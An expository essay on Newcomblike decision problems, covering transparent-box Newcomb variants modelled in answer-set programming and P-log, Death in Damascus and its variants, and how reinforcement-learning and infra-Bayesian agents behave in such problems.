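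*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that participants' mouse movements helped predict their decisions in advance with 73% accuracy. If that rate held for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, it would be well above the threshold at the usual stakes, and above the two thirds needed with $1 and $3. But a participant's mouse movements partly result from her deliberation. If the predictor fills box B only after watching them, her deliberation can still affect what goes into the box, and CDT gives her a reason to move the mouse as a one-boxer would.

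## When the agent is told the prediction: models in answer-set programming

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing the forecast. If box B is transparent too, the agent can see whether it holds the million, and so learns the forecast before choosing. The agent can then make its choice depend on the forecast, so the predictor has to account for how the forecast itself will affect the choice.

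Suppose the predictor fills box B exactly when it forecasts one-boxing. A contrarian agent takes both boxes if it sees the million and only box B if it sees that box B is empty, so either forecast would be false. A conforming agent does the reverse, so either forecast would be true and the predictor can choose between them. The agent gets $1,000,000 if the predictor fills the box and $1,000 if it leaves the box empty.

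Agents that follow CDT or EDT take both boxes whichever prediction they are told, so they are neither contrarian nor conforming, and only a prediction of two-boxing can come true. CDT still recommends two-boxing, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT now does too, because an agent that can see what is in box B learns nothing about it from its own choice.

### Testing for a stable model

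Answer-set programming offers a mechanical way to check which announcements can come true. The programmer writes rules that describe what counts as a solution, and a solver such as clingo looks for sets of facts that fit the description. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, dates the first research on these sets, called *stable models*, to the late 1980s. A typical rule looks like this:

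```
wet :- rain, not covered.
```

It means "the road is wet if it rains and the road is not covered". A rule with nothing after the ":-" sign is a fact. Here "not" has a special sense, in which "not covered" holds whenever there is no reason to believe "covered".

A stable model contains only what the rules support. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, state the principle as "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe." Gelfond and Rushton, in *Causal and Probabilistic Reasoning in P-log*, turn it into a definition, which for simple programs amounts to the following test:

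1. Guess a set of facts S.
2. Delete every rule that contains "not x" for some x in S.
3. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, since S gives no reason to doubt them.
4. Start with no facts and apply the remaining rules until they yield nothing new.
5. If the result is exactly S, then S is a stable model.

The small Newcomb programs below are illustrations and do not come from the literature. In them, "full" means box B holds the million, "one" means the agent takes only box B, and "two" means it takes both. Any atom missing from a stable model counts as false, so in a program that doesn't use "two", the absence of "one" means the agent takes both boxes.

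The contrarian agent with an accurate predictor looks like this:

```
one :- not full.
full :- one.
```

If S leaves out "full", the condition "not full" succeeds, and the rules yield "one" and then "full", which S doesn't contain. If S includes "full", step 2 deletes the upper rule and leaves nothing to start from, so the result is the empty set rather than S. The program therefore has no stable model. A real contrarian facing the boxes would still take one or both, and the predictor would be wrong. The missing model shows that nobody can predict this agent accurately and also let it see the prediction, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do.

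The conforming agent can be written with two defaults:

```
two :- not full.
full :- not two.
```

If S is {two}, step 2 deletes the rule for "full", and the other rule loses its condition and yields "two", so S passes. The set {full} passes in the same way. The empty set fails because the rules then yield both facts, and {two, full} fails because step 2 deletes both rules. The program therefore has two stable models and no rule for choosing between them. In one, the agent finds box B empty and takes both boxes. In the other, it finds the million and takes only box B.

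*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), a sequel to their 2025 paper of the same name, discusses a program of the same shape. Anna and Kilian are drinking tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer the door if the other doesn't. Rückschloß and Weitkämper give each model a probability of one half, because a reasoner with no further information has no reason to favour either. Under the same assumption, the conforming agent's expected payoff would be $500,500. But the assumption is much less safe here, since a predictor may have preferences. A predictor that pays the million with its own money could leave the box empty every time and still be right.

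The conforming agent can also be written without "not":

```
one :- full.
full :- one.
```

There is nothing to delete, and each rule needs the other's conclusion before it can apply, so the only stable model is the empty set. In that model, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes. The set {one, full} also satisfies both rules, but it is not stable because each of its facts is supported only by the other.

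*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) gives an example that shows why to exclude such sets. Two neighbouring houses each catch fire if the other is burning. If we treat these rules as equations, they have a solution in which both houses burn although no fire started. In the stable model, neither house burns, which is correct.

Unlike the fire in the house example, a full box needs no outside cause here. If the predictor puts the million in box B, the conforming agent will take only that box, and the prediction will be correct. Yet an agent that relied on this program would conclude that box B had to be empty, while the version with defaults allows it to contain the million. The two programs were meant to describe the same agent and predictor, but they differ because "full :- not two" fills the box unless there is a reason to expect two-boxing, while "full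 :- one" fills it only if there is a reason to expect one-boxing.

A safer encoding keeps the predictor's options, the agent's response and the requirement of accuracy apart:

```
{full}.
one :- full.
:- full, not one.
:- one, not full.
```

The first line lets the solver include or omit "full" freely. The two lines with nothing before ":-" rule out any set of facts in which the forecast is wrong. The program has two stable models, as it should for a conforming agent. Replacing the second line with "one :- not full." makes the agent a contrarian, and the program then has no stable model. If the agent always takes one box, or always takes both, the program has exactly one stable model.

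A missing model can do damage in a larger program, because the solver then rules out whatever assumption led to it. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper, pests survive in hot weather and stay in the field if the farmer applies no toxin. The farmer applies toxin if there are pests, unless he farms ecologically. If it is hot and he doesn't farm ecologically, the program has no stable model, so it implies that the weather can't be hot. Newcomb's problem can produce the same kind of mistake. If the solver is free to decide whether the agent is contrary, then

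```
one :- contrary, not full.
full :- one.
```

has a stable model only if the agent isn't. But an accurate predictor can't stop anyone from being contrary.

Some logic-programming methods allow facts to be unknown so that no program is left without a model. In *An Abductive Counterfactual Reasoning Approach in Logic Programming*, Pereira, Dietz and Hölldobler compare two of these, the weak completion and well-founded semantics. Both leave every fact unknown in programs with the same form as the contrarian program or the conforming program with defaults. For the conforming program without "not", the well-founded semantics makes both facts false, while weak completion again leaves them unknown. Every program gets an answer, but the answer no longer distinguishes an agent for whom no announcement can come true from one for whom two can.

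### Forecasting a rule instead of an act

The philosopher Christopher Meacham excludes contrarians from the problem. MacDermott and colleagues would instead have the predictor forecast the agent's decision rule, meaning its whole plan for responding to what it sees. In their version of the transparent problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing that box B is full.

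The table shows what a perfect predictor would do for each possible rule. The last column shows a variant in which the predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box on seeing it *empty*.

| Agent's rule | Forecast of the act itself | Forecast of the response to a full box | Forecast of the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box** | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
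| **Always take both** | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| **Conform** | full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| **Do the opposite** | no consistent forecast | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |

When the predictor forecasts a response, every rule leads to exactly one outcome, because the forecast depends only on the rule, and the act depends on the rule and the forecast. A contrarian can no longer make the forecast wrong. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor correctly foresees that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves box B empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

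The repair also allows a fair comparison of the decision theories when the predictor is only 99% accurate. Agents that follow CDT or EDT take both boxes whatever they see and have expected winnings of $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that either kind of agent would choose to bind itself in advance to take only box B if it is full, because this would raise its expected winnings to $990,010. FDT recommends following that plan even without being bound to it.

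However, the contrarian's rule earns either the least or the most, depending on which observation the predictor considers. FDT selects the rule with the best results, so it recommends being contrary when the predictor forecasts the response to an empty box. A story that mentions only "an accurate predictor" and "transparent boxes" therefore doesn't determine what FDT recommends.

The repair excludes the case that caused the problem, in which someone forecasts what the agent will actually do and tells it beforehand. Published election forecasts are an example, and a pollster who publishes one can't avoid the problem by forecasting how voters would have responded to a different announcement.

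Telling the agent the prediction also changes what the predictor's record means. When the contrarian sees that box B is empty and takes only that box, an onlooker would count an error, but the predictor made no error about how she would respond to a full box. Nobody ever tests that forecast, because she never sees a full box. Accuracy can therefore no longer mean the share of past one-boxers who found the million.

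Finally, the agent must see less than the predictor has forecast. A full box reveals only one part of the agent's rule. If the predictor had to announce the whole rule, the rule would have to cover the agent's response to every possible announcement, including the announcement of the rule itself. A contrarian could then do the opposite of whatever the announced rule prescribed for that case, and the original difficulty would return.

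### Observing and intervening in P-log

So far, "full :- one" has only expressed the predictor's accuracy. Rückschloß and Weitkämper read such rules causally, so that what follows ":-" causes what precedes it. To intervene on a fact, they delete every rule that could produce it and then either add the fact or leave it out. If we add "one" this way to a program that contains "full :- one", the box fills up. A causal decision theorist would rightly object that the rule reverses the order of events, because the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses.

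Baral and colleagues designed P-log to combine answer-set programming with probabilities and Pearl's account of causes. A P-log program declares some quantities random and can give the probabilities of their values under various conditions. If it gives no probabilities for a random quantity, the possible values are equally likely. The logical part of the program translates into an ordinary answer-set program whose stable models are the possible worlds. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its random outcomes, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1.

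One can then add two kinds of statement. The statement "obs(x)" records an observation and removes every world in which x is false. The statement "do(a = y)" works like Pearl's "do" operator: it sets the quantity a to y and switches off the random process that would normally determine it.

An example from Gelfond and Rushton shows how much this can matter. Stan has been bitten by one of two spiders, which are equally likely in his area. An experimental antivenom lowers the chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.6 for one spider and from 0.3 to 0.2 for the other. But past victims of the less deadly spider received it much more often. Among past victims with even odds of either bite, those who received the antivenom survived with probability 0.522, and those who didn't with probability 0.394. Treating the doctor's decision as an intervention instead gives Stan a survival probability of 0.4 with the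 antivenom and 0.5 without it, so the doctor should not administer it. Evidentialists can agree, because this doctor's decision is no evidence about which spider bit Stan.

Newcomb's problem is harder for the two sides to agree on, because there the agent's choice may really be evidence about the forecast. Here is a model of the original problem with an opaque box B, in slightly simplified notation:

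```
random(disposition). random(forecast). random(act).
pr(disposition = one) = 0.5.
pr(forecast = one | disposition = one) = 0.99.
pr(forecast = one | disposition = two) = 0.01.
pr(act = one | disposition = one) = 1.
pr(act = one | disposition = two) = 0.
full :- forecast = one.
```

The agent's disposition influences both the forecast and the act, but the act doesn't influence the forecast. Adding "obs(act = one)" removes the worlds in which the agent is disposed to take both boxes, so the chance that box B is full rises to 99%. Adding "do(act = one)" leaves the disposition at even odds, so the chance stays at 50%.

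| Statement added | Box B full, given "one" | Box B full, given "two" | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **obs(act)** | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **do(act)** | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **do(disposition)** | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The top row contains EDT's calculation and the middle row CDT's. The bottom row matches FDT's figures but uses only ordinary physical causation. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory that intervenes on the decision rule in this way *updateless CDT*, and it also takes one box in their transparent version. All three rows come from the same seven lines, so P-log can reproduce the disagreement exactly without favouring any theory.

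This model works because its dependencies aren't circular. If the forecast depended on the act and the act on an announced forecast, the program would not be what Gelfond and Rushton call *causally ordered*. They give "p if not q" together with "q if not p" as an example of a program that isn't, and the conforming agent with defaults has the same form.

Rules that loop through "not" can also make interventions give the wrong results, as Rückschloß and Weitkämper found when they extended their doorbell story. Anna hears the bell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and P-log's way of counting gives Anna a probability of 5/12 of answering the door. They added two children, Martina and Lukas, who get a chocolate bar if Anna answers. Each eats it if the other doesn't. Nothing the children do can affect who answers the door, but adding them to the model raises Anna's probability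 of answering to 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, Anna's probability falls back to 5/12.

The error comes from giving equal weight to every stable model that fits the same random outcomes. The chocolate splits each model in which Anna answers into two, so that side counts for more. The same thing happens to the conforming agent if a full box leads to a further choice:

```
car :- full, not house.
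house :- full, not car.
```

Adding these rules to the program with defaults gives three stable models, two of them with a full box. With equal weights, the chance of a million rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the agent has two ways of spending it. If the agent then intervened to rule out buying a car, the chance would fall again, as if a later purchase could change an earlier forecast. Rückschloß and Weitkämper fix this by working in causal order, assigning probabilities to each loop before considering anything causally downstream of it. This restores Anna's 5/12. It would also restore the conforming agent's 1/2, but that figure would still depend on the assumption that the predictor has no preference between the two forecasts.

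### What would have happened otherwise

An agent that has taken both boxes and found box B empty may ask what it would have received if it had taken only one. Conditioning can't answer this directly, because the agent knows that it took both, and the "do" operator alone leaves out what the agent has learned. Pearl's method for such counterfactuals has three steps. *Abduction* uses the observations to update beliefs about the background conditions, *action* changes the fact in question, and *prediction* works out what follows.

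*Using the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language P-log for Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Baral and Hunsaker, 2007) extends this kind of reasoning to P-log. Pereira and colleagues follow Pearl's steps without probabilities. In one of their examples, lightning starts a fire in a forest full of dry leaves. If the leaves had not been dry, there would have been no fire, provided lightning was the only possible cause. If an arsonist was also at work, the forest might have burned anyway. Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya later built a related system on the well-founded semantics and applied it to moral questions.

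Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, give a procedure for ProbLog, another probabilistic logic language. They make two copies of the program that share the same random background facts, enter the observations in one copy, and intervene in the other. In their example, a sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, when the chance of rain is 0.1. Someone sees that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. If the sprinkler had been off, the road would have been slippery with probability 0.1, because a running sprinkler means it is spring or summer, and without the sprinkler only rain could have made the road wet.

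The method requires the program's equations to have exactly one solution for every combination of background facts and every intervention. None of the three programs for transparent boxes meets this condition, because the contrarian's equations have no solution and the conforming agent's have two, with or without defaults. The model with a disposition meets it if the predictor's 1% error rate is written as an independent random fact.

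For the disappointed two-boxer, abduction then shows that the agent was disposed to take both boxes and that the predictor made no mistake. If the counterfactual changes only the act, the box stays empty and the agent would have received nothing. If the counterfactual changes the disposition, the prediction changes too, and the agent would have received $1,000,000. Both answers follow Pearl's three steps correctly, but the steps don't determine whether to change the act or the disposition, which is what the agent most needs to know when it decides.

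Giving the agent's disposition its own place in the program doesn't settle the matter either. MacDermott and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma between two players with identical source code. Intervening on the physical result of compiling one player's code leaves the other's policy unchanged, so defecting is the better choice. Supposing instead that the code compiles differently wherever it runs changes both policies, so cooperating is the better choice. A logic program can represent the policies as two facts with a common cause or as a single fact that both players share. The programmer has to choose between these representations before writing the first rule, and CDT and FDT give different answers about which to use.

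## Demons that punish the predicted choice: Death in Damascus and its variants

A contrarian facing transparent boxes tries to falsify a forecast it can see. Some payoff rules give an ordinary agent the same motive even when it cannot see the forecast. A *demon* is a predictor that punishes whichever act it has predicted. The agent does well only if it chooses an act the demon did not predict, but an accurate demon has probably predicted whatever the agent settles on.

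The standard example is a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous among decision theorists in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use a version in which the agent values its life at 1,000 and avoiding the trip to Aleppo at 1. Yesterday Death predicted which city the agent would be in, and he must now go there. If they are in the same city tomorrow, the agent dies.

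| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | 999 | −1 |

Let p be the agent's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats Death's location as fixed and gives the acts these values:

Stay: 1,000 × (1 − p)

Flee: 1,000 × p − 1

They are equal at p = 0.5005. CDT recommends fleeing if p is higher and staying if it is lower.

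The value of p depends on what the agent expects to do. Suppose Death's accuracy r is 0.99. If the agent is sure it will stay, p is 0.99, so staying is worth 10 and fleeing 989. If this convinces the agent that it will flee, p drops to 0.01, so fleeing is worth 9 and staying 990. Gibbard and Harper wrote of the doomed man that "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) calls this problem *decision instability*.

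Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for a CDT agent to get out of the loop. It can ride to Aleppo while still believing that it will stay in Damascus. It can keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives. It can stop after some number of revisions and do whatever then looks best. Or it can choose with a pseudo-random process that Death can predict but the agent cannot. None of the four improves its chance of survival.

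### Staying, fleeing and tossing a coin

Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids this difficulty. At r = 0.99, the agent survives with probability 0.01 whether it stays or flees, so staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 9. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same figures if Death's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. Under both theories, the agent should stay and save the fare.

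A CDT agent that flees about half the time does only half a unit worse on average. The loss becomes serious when the agent can make itself unpredictable, as Arif Ahmed pointed out in 2014. Suppose it can toss a fair coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, and flees on tails. Wherever Death is, the toss is worth 499.5, half the value of a life minus half the fare. EDT and FDT both recommend paying up to 489.5 for the coin.

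CDT recommends paying nothing for the coin toss. Whatever p is, the values CDT assigns to staying and fleeing average 499.5, so at least one option is always at least as good as the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who refuses to pay one dollar for the coin.

A causal decision theorist can correctly reply that the coin doesn't change which city Death has already chosen, but the agent knows that it will almost certainly die without the coin and has an even chance of surviving with it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

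The paper's next case is a harder problem for CDT. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000 and dying in a city is worth 0, but an agent who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501. Climbing therefore yields 500 if Death is on Olympus and −1 if he isn't. Either city yields 1,000 if Death is on Olympus and at least 0 if he isn't. Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. EDT and FDT recommend climbing if the predictor is perfect, and still do if its accuracy is as low as about two thirds.

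Levinstein and Soares think these cases should be less controversial than Newcomb's problem. That may well be true of the coin case. The Olympus case will probably persuade fewer people, because CDT's dominance argument against the climb is the same one it gives for taking both boxes. Someone who has already accepted that argument in Newcomb's problem, at a cost of nearly a million dollars, has little reason to reject it in the Olympus case.

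### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which an act is evidence of something bad about the agent. She can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Egan's story does not specify payoffs, so the ones here are illustrative. Refraining is worth 0. Pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if she is. The example also assumes that psychopaths make up 5% of the population, 95% of those who press and 1% of those who refrain. If s is her credence that she is a psychopath, then under CDT the expected value of pressing is 10 − 100s, so she is indifferent when s is 0.1.

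If she is sure she will refrain, s is 0.01 and pressing looks worth 9. If she is sure she will press, s is 0.95 and pressing looks worth −85. The loop is the same as in Damascus, but there the two acts are almost equally bad, so it hardly matters which one a theory selects. Here most people think she clearly shouldn't press. EDT also recommends against pressing, since it compares −85 for pressing with 0 for refraining. But CDT recommends pressing if she starts out fairly sure that she is not a psychopath, as most people do.

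Philosophers disagree about how much Egan's cases count against CDT. Ahmed (2010), who rejects CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that they don't refute it unless Newcomb's problem already has. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT, arguing that the button is no counterexample given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem.

*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* objects that Egan judges CDT's advice using a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one the advice is based on. The paper still finds it a problem that CDT can recommend an act that looks worse as soon as the agent has decided on it, and it's hard to see how anyone could form a steady intention to perform such an act.

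### Requiring a choice to survive being made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure she will make it. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem if the agent compares acts as CDT does. In Damascus neither city passes, so the requirement can't guide the choice unless the agent can randomise. Neither pressing the button nor refraining passes either. Refraining, which most people consider correct, fails because an agent who is sure she will refrain thinks pressing is worth 9.

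Soares and Fallenstein judge attempts to repair EDT, such as Jeffrey's, largely unsuccessful. One of their cases, given here in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, shows why. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying means she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even when she is almost certain that she will. Her choice therefore passes Jeffrey's test, although the payment has no effect on the termites.

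### Deliberating until nothing changes

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce defend a form of CDT based on Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent starts with some credence that she will perform each act, calculates which act looks better, and treats the result as new information.

Suppose Death is a perfect predictor and the agent starts out 90% sure that it will stay. Staying then looks worth 100 and fleeing 899. An agent that considers itself rational should now become more confident that it will flee, and therefore also that Death is in Aleppo. It raises its credence in fleeing a little, recalculates and repeats. If it never jumps straight to certainty, its credences can settle at 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing, where the two acts look equally good.

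Joyce permits the agent to choose either act, but Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what the agent should believe at this point, not what it should do. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in the conference version of their paper, suppose that the agent tosses a mental coin whose bias matches its credences. If an agent often faced such problems and believed each time that it would stay with probability 0.5005, but stayed 90% of the time, it would have ignored evidence about itself.

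This account describes a coherent state of mind for an agent in Damascus, but it still gives the agent no reason to buy the unpredictable coin.

In the button example, deliberation settles at s = 0.1, where the agent's credence that she will press is about 0.096. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues on similar grounds that CDT doesn't tell anyone to press, and that the agent should become undecided and unsure whether she is a psychopath. He prefers to count only the best of these undecided states, by some measure of goodness, as rationally acceptable.

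That answers the charge that CDT simply recommends pressing, but it leaves open what she should do when she has to act. Joyce's rule would allow her to press. If she instead presses with probability 0.096, and the statistics still apply to people who choose this way, she can expect to lose about 8 compared with never pressing, which is much less than 85 but still avoidable.

### A less accurate demon

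Death doesn't need to be a good predictor for the loop to start. If q is the agent's credence that it will stay, then

p = r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q).

Deliberation settles where p is 0.5005, which requires q = 0.5 + 0.0005/(2r − 1).

| Death's accuracy r | Value of staying under EDT | Gain from a free private coin | Credence in staying where CDT settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 499.5 | 0.5005 |
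| **0.99** | 10 | 489.5 | 0.5005 |
| **0.75** | 250 | 249.5 | 0.501 |
| **0.6** | 400 | 99.5 | 0.5025 |
| **0.51** | 490 | 9.5 | 0.525 |
| **0.501** | 499 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **0.5005** | 499.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005 or lower, an agent that is sure it will stay has no reason to change its mind, so the loop disappears and all three theories recommend staying. EDT switches to one-boxing at the same accuracy in the usual Newcomb problem, because the $1,000 there is a thousandth of the $1 million, just as the fare here is a thousandth of the prize.

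Above that point, CDT's instability hardly depends on the predictor's accuracy, but it matters more in practice as accuracy rises. At r = 0.6, an agent that can't settle on a city still survives 40% of the time, and using a private coin raises that only to about 50%. Someone who finds CDT's advice absurd at 0.99 may see little wrong with it at 0.51, although the reasoning is the same.

### How FDT's answer depends on the demon

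FDT avoids the loop in Damascus only if Death's prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. If Death relied on a statistical profile instead, an FDT agent would treat his location as fixed, just as a CDT agent does. An FDT agent that didn't know its own profile could then fall into the same loop, because its inclination to stay would be evidence that Death expected it to stay.

The psychopath button raises the same issue. Levinstein and Soares think the most natural reading is that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The agent's decision procedure then helps determine whether she is a psychopath, and FDT recommends refraining because pressing would make her one. They acknowledge another reading, on which psychopathy affects behaviour by bypassing a person's reasoning. FDT then uses the 5% base rate in the example above. Pressing is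 worth 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 whenever her reasoning controls what she does, so FDT recommends it.

Joyce's Murder Lesion has this second structure. An agent can shoot at a tyrant or not. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

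Two thirds of shooters have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and advises against it. CDT becomes indifferent when the agent's credence that she has the lesion reaches 0.25. To apply FDT, Levinstein and Soares need more detail about how the lesion works, so they assume that some people automatically shoot or refrain, whatever FDT recommends, and that the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. Where FDT's recommendation has an effect, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it.

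They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside an FDT agent's control. Two-boxers make the same defence when asked why they aren't rich. It may be a good defence, but if it is, average earnings can't settle the dispute between FDT and CDT until both sides agree on what the agent controls.

### Newcomb insurance

CDT can also become unstable when nobody intends to punish the agent. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, box A is empty and box B holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before opening a box, the agent must also bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

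| Plan | Forecast: one-box | Forecast: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one, bet wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both, bet right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both, bet wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. EDT recommends taking one box and betting that the forecast was right, which is worth $85. CDT rejects that plan, because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more whatever the forecast. It also rejects taking both and betting "right", because taking one and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more.

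Neal shows that a participant who follows CDT can't settle on either of the remaining plans. If she expects to take one box, she thinks the forecast was probably one-boxing, so taking both and betting "wrong" looks worth $135, compared with $75 for taking one and betting "wrong". Once she expects to take both boxes, the same bet looks worth only $15, and she changes her mind again.

If she decides one step at a time, the instability disappears. After choosing her boxes, she should think the forecast was right with probability 0.8 and bet accordingly. If she foresees this, she will take one box when she initially thinks the forecast was one-boxing, and both when she thinks it was two-boxing. Either decision strengthens the belief that led to it. The problem is that she ends up with one of the two plans that CDT rejected when she compared whole plans.

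Neal thinks no predictor could achieve this accuracy by ordinary methods. He imagines a participant with a button that switches her choice and a hidden timer that will soon make it final. If she presses the button whenever the other choice looks better, she keeps switching, and her final choice depends on exactly when the timer runs out. A distracting thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change it. Only a detailed simulation of her could predict her final choice with even 80% accuracy.

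With such a simulation, she may be the simulated person herself, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Neal calculates that taking one box and betting "right" is then ratifiable and worth close to $125, more than any other stable choice, so CDT and EDT agree.

The argument holds when the people being predicted really do keep changing their minds. In Death in Damascus, it suggests that a sufficiently indecisive traveller's wavering acts like a private coin toss, so Death's accuracy against her would fall towards one half. This does not protect a participant who follows a stable rule, or a program whose source code and random seed the predictor can read.

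Neal leaves open whether the argument covers similar problems, such as the "adversarial offer" of Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box he predicted the buyer would not take. He can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so the buyer must think at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of holding $3. CDT therefore always recommends buying, although buyers lose money on average if the seller is right more than two thirds of the time.

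### What learning agents do

An agent can reach the same predicament without following any decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that have brought the most reward. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward from each action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study such learners where the reward also depends on the learner's *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They give the example of a driverless car, which other drivers may cut in front of more often if they know that it always drives cautiously.

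If the learner's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates of each action's expected reward become accurate if its policy settles, and that it eventually almost always picks the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose its policy settled while it still regularly chose an action that had a lower expected reward under that policy than some alternative. Its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and it would stop regularly choosing the worse action, contradicting the assumption that its policy had settled.

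In this version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable one-boxer earns 10 each time and a reliable two-boxer earns 5. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that keeps trying both actions can therefore settle only on two-boxing, even though it would earn more by reliably one-boxing. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can settle on one-boxing, because it never discovers the extra 5.

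In this version of Death in Damascus, the learner gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. Death knows the probability that the learner will choose each city, but can't see the outcome when the learner randomises. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

Whether a learner can find it depends on how it explores. An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small and shrinking share of random choices. It can never give the two cities equal probability, so its policy can't settle. At each moment it strongly favours one city, and Death is very likely to be there.

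A *softmax* learner can mix between actions. It chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, and favours them more strongly as its temperature parameter falls. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a variant in which dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds each for every cooling speed. The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

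Slow cooling doesn't always lead a softmax learner to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. But they also construct the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, it moves away again because of its own estimates.

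They conjecture that the same learners also fail in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. Always playing rock would produce only draws, but paper would then look better, and once the learner switched to paper, scissors would look better. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which averages −3 per round. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles.

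### Planning for the worst case

These learners fail partly because they estimate the value of actions when the reward depends on the whole policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that evaluate policies directly. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its models of the world and averages over them. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can also hold a set of models without assigning them probabilities. It scores each policy by how well that policy would do under whichever model in the set is worst for it, and chooses the highest-scoring policy.

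Suppose such an agent is in Damascus and knows only that Death is in one of the two cities and can't predict how the agent's coin will land. Staying might yield 0 and fleeing might yield −1, but tossing a fair coin yields 499.5 on average whichever city Death is in. The agent should therefore toss the coin, and it doesn't need to know how accurate Death's predictions are.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus from Bell and colleagues, but they give no figures. They give more detail on their Newcomb experiment, in which one box held $1, the other held either $10 or nothing, and the predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose optimally, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

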